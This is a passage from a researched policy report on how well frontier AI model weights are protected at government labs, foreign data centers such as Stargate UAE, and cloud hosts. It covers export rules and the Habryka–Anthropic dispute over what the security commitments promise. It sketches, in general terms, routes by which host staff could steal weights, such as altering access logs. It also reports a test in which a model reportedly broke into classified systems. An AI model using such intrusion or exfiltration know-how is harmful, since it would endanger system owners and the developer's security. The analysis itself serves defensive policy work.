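Anyone with an account can probe a commercial service for software flaws by sending it requests, but a remote attacker would first have to find a way onto Venado's network. Getting the weights out would be harder still, because Venado has no ordinary internet connection to carry terabytes of data. The thief would probably need to smuggle out a drive or find a link that the laboratory had overlooked. The staff have also gone through background checks for their clearances, which few cloud companies could demand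 of all their technicians.

A government site can be better isolated than a developer's own service. RAND's SL5 exempts production use from its isolation rule because customers have to be able to reach a public service. A government site that serves a few thousand scientists on a closed network can do without that exemption.

The protection has limits. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached control systems that had no internet connection, and Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied secret files from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) cites an Associated Press report in which an unnamed US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in secure government systems during a test. At a hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems"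 within hours, attributing the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

Warner's claim is secondhand, and neither he nor the official named the systems. It is also unclear whether the testers started outside the networks or already had access, which matters a great deal for an isolated site. The claim is a good reason not to treat the word "classified" as proof of security, particularly as attackers gain access to similar tools, but it can't show that Venado is vulnerable.

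At Los Alamos, a Vox reporter saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network, including its own closed one. Model weights can't be protected this way while in use, because they have to stay loaded on machines that answer requests all day.

An isolated network can also be large. The three laboratories that share Venado, including Livermore, near San Francisco, already move model weights between their sites. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that they trained jointly by exchanging updated weights after each round, so that none had to hand over its data. A memorandum between the laboratories sets the rules for these transfers. The model is theirs, not OpenAI's, but the project shows that sending weights between sites is becoming routine there.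 OpenAI would need to know whether its own weights could be moved the same way.

### What the developer gives up

When prompts contain nuclear secrets, a developer can't monitor them from its own offices. At Los Alamos, OpenAI researchers with security clearances review use cases instead. Approving a research project in advance is a much weaker check than seeing what people ask the model each day, and it wouldn't reveal an administrator copying the weights. The laboratory has to detect that itself. It may be better than OpenAI at catching spies, but OpenAI has no independent way to find out whether its weights have been stolen.

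Repairs also take longer. A developer that learns of a flaw in its serving software can fix its own machines within hours, while an isolated site has to bring in the fix, test it and install it locally. The delay is less dangerous than it would be on a public service because fewer people can reach the flaw, so it mainly helps an attacker who is already inside.

The NNSA's own leader, Brandon Williams, also sees a drawback to isolation, but his concern is outdated technology rather than stolen weights. He warned that when organizations build silos, industry has moved on by the time they finish a project, FedScoop reports. Jamison adds that Williams wants commercial cloud platforms to replace the agency's isolated development environments. A cloud company that can quickly deliver new tools to a classified network can also quickly deliver security fixes, so this change would reduce the delay.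 It would also bring more of the company's staff and software into contact with the weights.

The power to revoke access to a model is the hardest for a developer to keep. Even a developer that controls the keys for its connected machines can't remotely switch off an air-gapped machine, because that machine has to get its key locally. Hardware that makes keys expire might restore some control, but someone would have to renew them at the site. Without such hardware, the developer depends on the government to delete the copy when asked. The two sides can disagree about how a model is used, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did, and the developer would be in a weaker position in such a dispute if the government already had a working copy.

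A government might have grounds to keep the weights. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing at the NNSA office that funded the laboratories' joint project, said the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified data. The project's leader, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, said commercial models often fall short on the agency's questions. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained o3 further on classified data. If a laboratory did so, the new weights might reveal parts of that data, and the government could hardly let the developer remove them from the facility.

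Foreign intelligence services have wanted to get into Los Alamos since the 1940s, and a frontier model there gives them another reason. The weights may not change their plans much, because a spy who got that far would probably value the nuclear data more. But Los Alamos has to expect attacks from the leading state services, which are at the top of RAND's scale, and some of them may already have worked for years to get in. A spy recruited for nuclear secrets could also go after the weights with little extra effort.

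How much that matters depends on the model. OpenAI had already released o3 to the public when the briefcases arrived, so a thief could have tried commercial data centers that also held it. A stolen copy would now be worth much less because OpenAI has since released several newer models. A government facility becomes a more attractive target if it receives a model that the developer doesn't sell elsewhere, or a special version with fewer restrictions, because a thief would have few other places to look for it.

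## What do data centers in the UAE and other countries add?

A developer that serves a model from a data center abroad puts its weights under another country's laws, often in a building that a local company owns and guards. By contrast, OpenAI's own government protects the weights OpenAI has at Los Alamos. An overseas site may be as well defended as an American one, but the developer has less say over who works there. If relations between the two countries break down, the developer may not be able to get its copies back.

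The best-known plan of this kind is Stargate UAE, a very large data center near Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### Stargate UAE so far

Six companies announced the project in May 2025. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the version on the UAE president's website, the Emirati technology company G42 would build the data center, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. NVIDIA would supply the chips and Cisco the network, and the Japanese investor SoftBank was the sixth partner. They planned one gigawatt of capacity, starting with 200 megawatts in 2026. (Companies usually give the size of an AI data center as the electrical power it can use.)

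Stargate UAE is the one-gigawatt first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to an October 2026 commentary in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, people often confuse the two, and the other four gigawatts are still only planned.

In October 2026, the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, and quoted an executive of a state-owned AI company as saying that work had never stopped. The commentary in The National, from the same month, called the progress unclear. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on November 18, lists the site as under construction with no capacity in operation.

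Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 200 megawatts of capacity in December 2026, but its newest satellite image dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. It based the projection on a comparison with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that was running more than a year late. Stargate UAE may well open around the turn of the year, but none of these accounts confirms that it is operating, so it may not hold any frontier weights yet.

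Epoch AI estimates that the site's 200-megawatt first stage would provide as much computing power as 253,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. It expects the full gigawatt around January 2028 and estimates that it would match two million H100s. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) gives a timeline of up to three years for the full gigawatt. At either size, OpenAI could keep several models' weights loaded on many groups of servers at once.

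### Which models, and under whose control?

The partners named no models in their launch statement. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, promised that every UAE government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to "the world's most advanced AI models". The partners also promised fast responses for users nearby. The two governments noted in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

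Serving those people from Abu Dhabi requires weights there, but not OpenAI's newest ones. OpenAI could keep its most capable model at American sites for the model's first months and send older or smaller models to the Gulf, which would make a theft there much less damaging. Ellison's promise suggests a different plan, but he was speaking at a launch, and for Oracle rather than OpenAI.

The launch statement contains no specific measures for protecting weights. The nearest is Cisco's "zero-trust security", which requires users and devices to prove their identity each time they connect to the network, even from inside the building. This makes it harder for an intruder to move from one machine to another, but it does little against a technician with physical access to the server.

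The Commerce Department's release includes promises about the wider campus. The UAE committed to preventing "diversion", the export control term for goods ending up with someone other than the approved buyer. The two governments also said they would tighten checks on customers and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. These promises mainly concern who gets to use the chips, and a list of approved customers does not stop an employee from copying a file of model weights.

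On the three control questions, Stargate UAE looks similar to an ordinary cloud rental by a developer, with G42 as the cloud company. G42 builds the site, and Epoch AI thinks it probably owns the chips too. OpenAI is one of the operators, so its own staff may run the serving software, as they would on machines it rents in Ohio. But the launch statement does not specify how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work or which partners will hold the decryption keys. If Oracle manages the machines while OpenAI manages the models, the security of the weights will depend on the staff of G42, Oracle and OpenAI.

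### What changes under a foreign host

A gigawatt site needs a lot of people. Even if OpenAI sends its own engineers to run the models, local staff and contractors will maintain the power supply, fix the cooling and replace faulty servers. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, told a conference in November 2026 that protection has to cover substations, cable routes and "every vendor with remote access".

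Al Kuwaiti also said that data centers have to be secured as "sovereign assets". A government that thinks this way will probably spend heavily on guarding them, which helps the developer, but it may also expect to inspect the site, vet the workers and decide what monitoring equipment is installed.

A host government can order a company on its territory to admit officials or hand over equipment. American developers are subject to demands from the United States wherever they keep their weights, and a site abroad adds a second government that can make demands. In Abu Dhabi, that government could go to G42, which could open the building without OpenAI's help. It might not need a formal order, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

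There is no public sign that the UAE wants to take anyone's weights, and it has good reasons not to. It can already pay to use the models. A discovered theft would threaten its supply of American chips, on which its whole AI program depends, and its attempt to become what Al Kuwaiti called "the world's most trusted digital hub". These reasons would restrain the government as long as relations with Washington are good, but they would have less effect on a technician bribed by a third country.

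If relations broke down, the UAE could seize the site, including the chips and whatever was on them. OpenAI would be better placed to respond than at Los Alamos, where the machine is isolated, because it would have a network connection to the UAE site. It could erase the weights remotely or refuse to release decryption keys, provided it acted before losing the connection. If a server was still running when it was seized, the weights in its memory would be readable unless the hardware could hide them from someone with physical possession of the machine.

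OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep its host happy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that the company had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi, including some with the government and sovereign investment institutions. Funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that depends on its host for a building, customers and capital will find it more awkward to withdraw a model over a security concern it can't prove.

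### G42, China and Microsoft

American concern about G42 predates Stargate. Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule* reports that the House Select Committee on China had long warned about the company's ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and to other Chinese firms. In May 2025, when the Trump administration was considering large chip sales to G42, the committee's top Republican, John Moolenaar, called for safeguards before any more agreements went ahead. Some national security officials in the administration also worried that computing equipment or AI systems in the Gulf could benefit China's military, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

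Most of this argument has been about chips. Critics feared that Chinese companies would obtain the chips or rent time on them through a cloud in the UAE. Neither would give those companies OpenAI's weights, but the same ties could put weights at risk indirectly. A company that supplies network equipment may still be able to update it, which could give the company a way into the network. Staff who have worked closely with a Chinese partner may also be easier for Chinese intelligence to approach.

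G42 and the UAE have made commitments in response to these concerns. G42 told US lawmakers in 2024 that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies, NDTV Profit reports. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

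In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in the United States what it builds at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer". The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) also quotes the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, as saying the approval reflected the confidence between the two governments. Outsiders can't check either remark. The approval is better evidence, because American officials who could see more than the public decided that G42's commitments were good enough, at least for chips.

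Microsoft had made a similar judgment in April 2024, when it agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board, and the deal required G42 to end its relationship with Huawei. The Biden White House called this a positive development.

The terms that Silicon UK and NDTV Profit describe cover G42's suppliers and investments, and they make it less likely that Chinese equipment will be near Microsoft's systems. Protecting weights from G42's own staff would take different measures, such as limits on who can enter the server rooms and who can administer the machines. Microsoft's board seat gives it a view of G42's strategy, but a director wouldn't normally see a data center's access logs.

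Later deals came with security conditions that the public can't read. Smith said in November 2025 that Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" before it could use advanced chips in the UAE, and the Commerce Department required "rigorous security and reporting" from G42. NDTV Profit's sources declined to describe the conditions attached to G42's approval. Those conditions could include rules for storing weights, or only rules to keep Chinese entities from getting the chips.

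Microsoft and OpenAI also have different kinds of influence over G42. Microsoft was investing money that G42 wanted, so it could set conditions before paying. OpenAI is G42's customer or tenant, and MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has owned part of OpenAI since 2024. OpenAI's stronger leverage is that it can decline to send its models.

### Iranian strikes and a scattered campus

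When the partners announced Stargate UAE, the Gulf states were still marketing themselves as safe havens. War broke out in February 2026. Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported in September that AWS's services in the region were still disrupted.

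Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the location, which had not been public, was near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed. According to the commentary in The National, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, warned in October that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed.

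These attacks mostly threaten the service. A missile that hits a server destroys a copy of the weights but doesn't give anyone else a copy. The developer can load the original somewhere else, so it loses hardware and customers' time. The March strikes show that Gulf data centers can go down for months, but they are weak evidence about theft. It is also unclear from press accounts whether the damaged AWS buildings held any frontier weights. Even Claude Opus 5, released months later, may have no copy in the UAE or Bahrain.

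An attack could still give a thief a chance to steal the weights. Rescue crews and repair contractors would need to enter a building whose locks and cameras may have failed, and someone would have to account for every disk in the wreckage. A missing disk wouldn't matter much if the developer had encrypted it and kept the keys elsewhere. The bigger danger might be that operators rushing to restore service would load the weights onto replacement machines before anyone had properly secured those machines.

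Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus because of the war. Four of them said that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site. Officials were considering building some of the data centers underground and adding air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and electronic jamming. The first phase would go ahead at its current location, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

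All of these people spoke anonymously, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review", so its statement doesn't rule out what the sources described.

Spreading data centers across more sites helps protect against missiles, because one strike can no longer disable everything, but it probably increases the risk of theft, because every extra site adds guards and technicians. Each site also needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, according to the commentary in The National, and therefore its own contractors.

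The commentary also notes that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Inference, or answering customers' requests, depends on this much less because each site can serve different users. Smaller, scattered sites are therefore better suited to inference than to training, and using them for inference would put copies of the weights in more places.

Some of the new defenses would also hinder thieves. An underground data center has few entrances, and guards can watch all of them. According to Reuters' sources, officials were also considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. If a developer's model ran in one of those, the UAE's armed forces might well control who could enter. The developer would then have given up about as much control as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, but to a foreign military.

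### Export rules for weights and for chips

The United States briefly planned to regulate where closed weights could go. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control didn't apply to openly published models.

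The rule had three main parts, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. A company would need a license to send advanced chips or covered weights to anyone in any country. If it met certain security requirements, it could send them to low-risk countries and approved users without a license. The rule also set security conditions for storing models in countries with a higher risk of diversion.

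Through the storage conditions, the government would have set a minimum standard for guarding weights at overseas sites like Stargate UAE, instead of leaving this to a contract between the developer and its host. The rule also applied to cloud companies. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a company that rented out machines risked aiding a violation in some cases, and was supposed to ask whether its customer intended to export the model.

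None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The two governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus two days later, and the companies announced Stargate UAE the following week.

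The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it with a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule also deleted the export category for weights. The United States therefore no longer has an export control specifically for closed weights. Other export rules, such as those on sanctioned buyers, may still block a particular transfer.

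The new rule focuses on chips and who uses them remotely. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop foreign companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Exporters must also find out how the data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't tell them enough, the law presumes the exporters know it serves such companies. Connected sites count as one, so the UAE couldn't avoid the limit by splitting up its campus.

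Chips for the UAE also need a license, except for buyers the US government has already approved. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists these buyers under a separate rule of July 2026. They include UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, were approved for only 270 days, until about April 2027. To stay approved after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes the application process as undefined.

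This deadline gives Washington some influence over how G42 protects American technology. BIS could ask about model weights when it decides whether to renew the approval, even though it no longer licenses their export. The threat of refusal works best on a host that still needs more chips, and refusing wouldn't remove weights already in Abu Dhabi.

The chip rules may also affect who hosts weights in other countries. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), qualifying users with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Singapore or São Paulo more easily than a local competitor. If this leads developers to choose American hosts,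 it will keep some weights out of foreign-owned data centers. BIS, however, justified the license requirement by the risk that chips would be diverted.

American policy encourages more sites abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports program to promote packages of American chips, models and applications to other countries. A foreign buyer that wants to run such a package in its own country will need the model weights there.

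The case for dropping the control on weights is partly that developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their most valuable files, and a license for every new country would have slowed them down. Chips are also easier to regulate, because officials can count and inspect them, while a file can cross a border unnoticed. But a theft of weights could also harm people outside the deal, for instance if a hostile state used the model for cyberattacks. A developer eager to sign with a foreign host may not take that harm seriously enough. The storage conditions were meant for such cases, and nothing in the chip rules clearly replaces them.

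### American and local operators abroad

Stargate UAE is between two other ways of running a cloud in the region. AWS runs its own services in the UAE and Bahrain, so its software staff answer to an American company, though the host state's laws apply to the buildings. Core42's arrangement is more local. Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026) describes Core42's "sovereign" cloud, which is built on Microsoft's Azure with added controls over where data is stored, how it is governed and who monitors it. More than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities use it.

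How exposed the weights are depends on what Core42's staff can administer. If they only manage customers' accounts and check that data stays in the country, while Microsoft runs any models, the weights would be exposed to much the same people as at any other Azure site in the UAE. If they also manage the servers that run the models, the G42 group has access at the software level that it isn't supposed to have at Stargate, where OpenAI and Oracle are the operators. The newspaper's description of the platform fits either case.

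Ahmed Labib, a vice president at Core42, said customers want such a service because a government body or bank that has found a suitable product still can't go ahead with a project unless it can show where the data sits and which controls apply. The credit rating agency S&P expects joint ventures to be important for this reason, with a foreign cloud company supplying the technology and a local partner keeping operational control of the data centers.

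These demands resemble those of the European customers who wanted a cloud company, rather than Anthropic, to run Claude, but Gulf customers prefer a local operator. A country that won't let its prompts leave can use a closed model only if the weights are stored inside its borders. If it also insists on a local operator, the developer must either lose those customers or give a foreign company's staff access to the machines that run its model.

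## What do security promises and laws say about hosts?

When a model runs on machines that another company's staff can access, outsiders rarely see how well those staff protect the weights. They can only read what the developer has promised and what the law requires. Anthropic has published unusually detailed promises, but a public dispute in November 2025 showed that it is hard to tell whether those promises cover the employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

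### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (RSP, 2025), the version in force at the time, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was its set of measures for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 as a precaution.

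Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the security standard in full. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

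In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic limited the promise to guarding against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. This excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. The footnote didn't define "insider". In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 change that excluded all sophisticated insiders as "a minor revision". Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

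The standard also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. Anthropic says partners must implement equivalent controls and names nine, including audit logs, limits on access by job role, approval of access to model deployments, tests by hired attackers and "insider threat protections". None of the nine is a physical measure such as guards or cameras, although the list may not be complete.

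### The case that Anthropic broke its promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft. He started from the premise that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which run Claude in ordinary data centers. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the service to a machine of its choice. He thought a competent team with physical access to a running machine could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Since Anthropic had promised to withstand such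 teams and probably couldn't, he concluded that it was violating its policy.

Habryka expected Anthropic's defenders to say that companies this large belong among the ten or so excluded groups. He replied that this theft wouldn't require unknown software flaws, and that a list including Amazon and Google would have to include far more than ten organizations. The second point is stronger, because the standard excludes groups based on their capabilities, regardless of the method they use. Nobody from Anthropic relied on this exclusion in the discussion.

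He inferred the location of the weights from the regions where Claude is offered, which is weak evidence. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because a thief needs only one suitable building.

The claim about physical access matters more, but Habryka had no direct evidence for it. He noted that Anthropic had helped write a paper recommending protections against hosts, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts didn't yet have them. That inference is reasonable, but Anthropic could have negotiated special arrangements it doesn't publish.

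In a postscript he went further and guessed that the Microsoft partnership exposed the weights to many attackers weaker than a state. He understood Microsoft's data centers to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but said he was "really not confident" in the guess. The guess may also have been premature, because Anthropic only later added the option of hosting Claude on Azure.

### Anthropic's replies

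Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for any of the deployments Habryka named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with the support of its top executives. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

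Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, publicly gave the same answer, that the threat was out of scope because of the May exclusion. He said this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

The two replies are compatible, but together they are a weaker promise than Clinton's first answer seems to be on its own. A developer can apply ASL-3 at every site and still offer no assurance against a host's most privileged staff if the standard excludes them.

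### Who counts as an insider?

The 2025 documents mostly support Habryka's reading of "insiders" as people who work for Anthropic. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". Anthropic justified the May exclusion in the policy's record of changes by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Amazon's technicians are not Anthropic's employees, and the standard covers partners in a separate clause.

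Karnofsky's reading has some support in ordinary usage. He cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorized access form a natural category. They are all hard to protect against for much the same reasons, and a company has its own interest in keeping the group small and vetted.

A commenter who searched RAND's 2024 report on securing weights for "insider" found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which leaves room for insiders who aren't employees. Almost everywhere else, the report mentions only employees. Anthropic demands "insider threat protections" at partner companies, which shows it thinks partners have insiders too, but it may consider them the partner's insiders rather than its own.

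Habryka also asked between five and 15 people, as well as Claude and Gemini, and reported that they agreed with him. Their agreement adds little evidence because he chose the people and wrote the questions.

Karnofsky said he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to model weights. Habryka answered that the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which a host's employee can have without permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights, and that he had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way.

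This concession weakened his first answer. If only people with authorized access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, Anthropic would have promised protection against most of a host's staff, and whether it kept the promise would depend on whether they could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult for them but said he wasn't personally confident.

The table sets out what each reading implies. The numbers are Habryka's rough personal estimates, and he didn't explain how he reached them.

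| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | How many people? | What did ASL-3 promise about a host's staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to systems that process weights | 50 to 100, the number Habryka says readers expected | Protection against them, unless another exclusion applies |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights | Mostly people at Anthropic, according to Karnofsky | Protection against those without authorization |
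| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | 2,000 to 3,000 | None against those who can reach the machines |

The two men were arguing about a theft ordered by a cloud company's executives. Under the broadest reading, Anthropic would also have promised nothing about a technician who takes a bribe from a criminal group, because that person has access to the machines.

### How likely is theft by a host?

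Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of this kind of theft. He gave a "something like 6%" chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's emissions-test cheating scandal, which was enormous but did happen.

These are one person's guesses. The 6% is the chance that the company decides to make an attempt, which might fail. Attempts by employees acting alone would add to that chance. Even if the 6% was correct, a year without an attempt was by far the most likely outcome, so an uneventful year would be little evidence against it.

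Karnofsky worried mainly about theft by individuals and small terrorist groups, since ASL-3 is meant to keep models that could help make weapons away from them. If Google secretly obtained Claude's weights, a terrorist would be no closer to having them. He therefore thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers was enough at this level of capability, though it might not be later. This is a good reason to give theft by a cloud company's executives a low priority, but a weaker reason to leave out a bribed technician, who might sell a copy to anyone.

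Habryka didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He called it "a fine call" not to defend against major American competitors, provided that the policy made this clear. He thought there was about a 75% chance that a neutral third party would prefer his reading, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was even good for the world. His larger complaint was that a policy ought to mean something definite. Karnofsky accepted that his own reading might be the unusual one and said he would push to have the policy clarified or revised in its next version.

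### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

The next version came out on February 24, 2026. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the disputed standard. Karnofsky led the development, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It omits the old list of attackers and the clause on third-party environments. Under the nearest provision, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The policy refers back to the existing ASL-3 protections, so the 2025 requirements for partners presumably still apply, but readers have to infer this.

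Anthropic now describes its security in regular risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections cover non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It still excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined, as before, as people with access to "systems that process model weights". The report did not include the clarification that Karnofsky had offered to seek.

Anthropic's reason for excluding these insiders had changed, however. In May 2025, it argued that the threats covered by ASL-3 didn't warrant protection against them. In February 2026, it said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more candid and more useful to a customer or regulator, because it describes a gap in the defenses and not just a judgment about whether protection is warranted.

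Anthropic also listed ten notable controls, and most of them govern its own employees and accounts. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, only approved software runs on staff devices, and privileged accounts must log in again every hour. These controls make it hard for someone who steals an Anthropic engineer's password to reach the weights. The controls do much less to stop a host's technician, who doesn't need an Anthropic account to reach the weights. On Bedrock, Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to apply equivalent controls.

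One of the ten, a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, could in principle also slow down a host's employee, but only if that employee couldn't change the limit or carry the data out of the building.

Security promises also depend on the model, so two models in the same building may come with different ones. In February 2026, Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. It required ASL-3 protections for the first two but not for Haiku. The older, weaker ASL-2 standard is meant only to stop most opportunistic attackers, though it includes regular reviews of suppliers' security.

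Anthropic's latest risk report, from August 2026, kept the exclusion, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Corporate espionage was in scope, but sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods were not. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop those attackers. It also said that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers of "uneven security maturity". That comes close to conceding Habryka's premise that the hosts limit how secure the weights can be.

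Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without indicating which six, according to the same summary. Its policy provides for a yearly third-party review of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether the protections work. Williams and Freund similarly criticize the policy as a whole for still relying largely on self-reporting.

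After security incidents during testing, Anthropic also announced new requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. These requirements cover what a partner may do with a model, but they don't settle who counts as an insider at a cloud company.

### Stronger security as a recommendation

Under the old policy, Anthropic expected to adopt stricter security as its models became more capable. Williams and Freund report that protection at roughly RAND's SL4, meant to stop leading state hacking groups, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections, but it has dropped its commitment to reach SL4 regardless of what competitors do.

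This matters for hosts because SL4 calls for measures such as confidential computing, which could keep their administrators from reading the weights. Anthropic may still adopt these measures. It has committed to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better and the cost is comparable, and it has started ambitious security research projects. But neither comes with a date by which Amazon's or Google's staff will be unable to read the weights.

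For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends protection even against insiders "with maximal levels of access". But it says developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". By that reasoning, Google, which both hosts Claude and competes with Anthropic, would not have to be kept away from Claude's weights if both companies answered to the same strict regulator. No such regime exists, so for now Google remains a possible threat under the recommendation.

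### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires security controls for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability, in part to prevent theft of the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale and recommends between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do.

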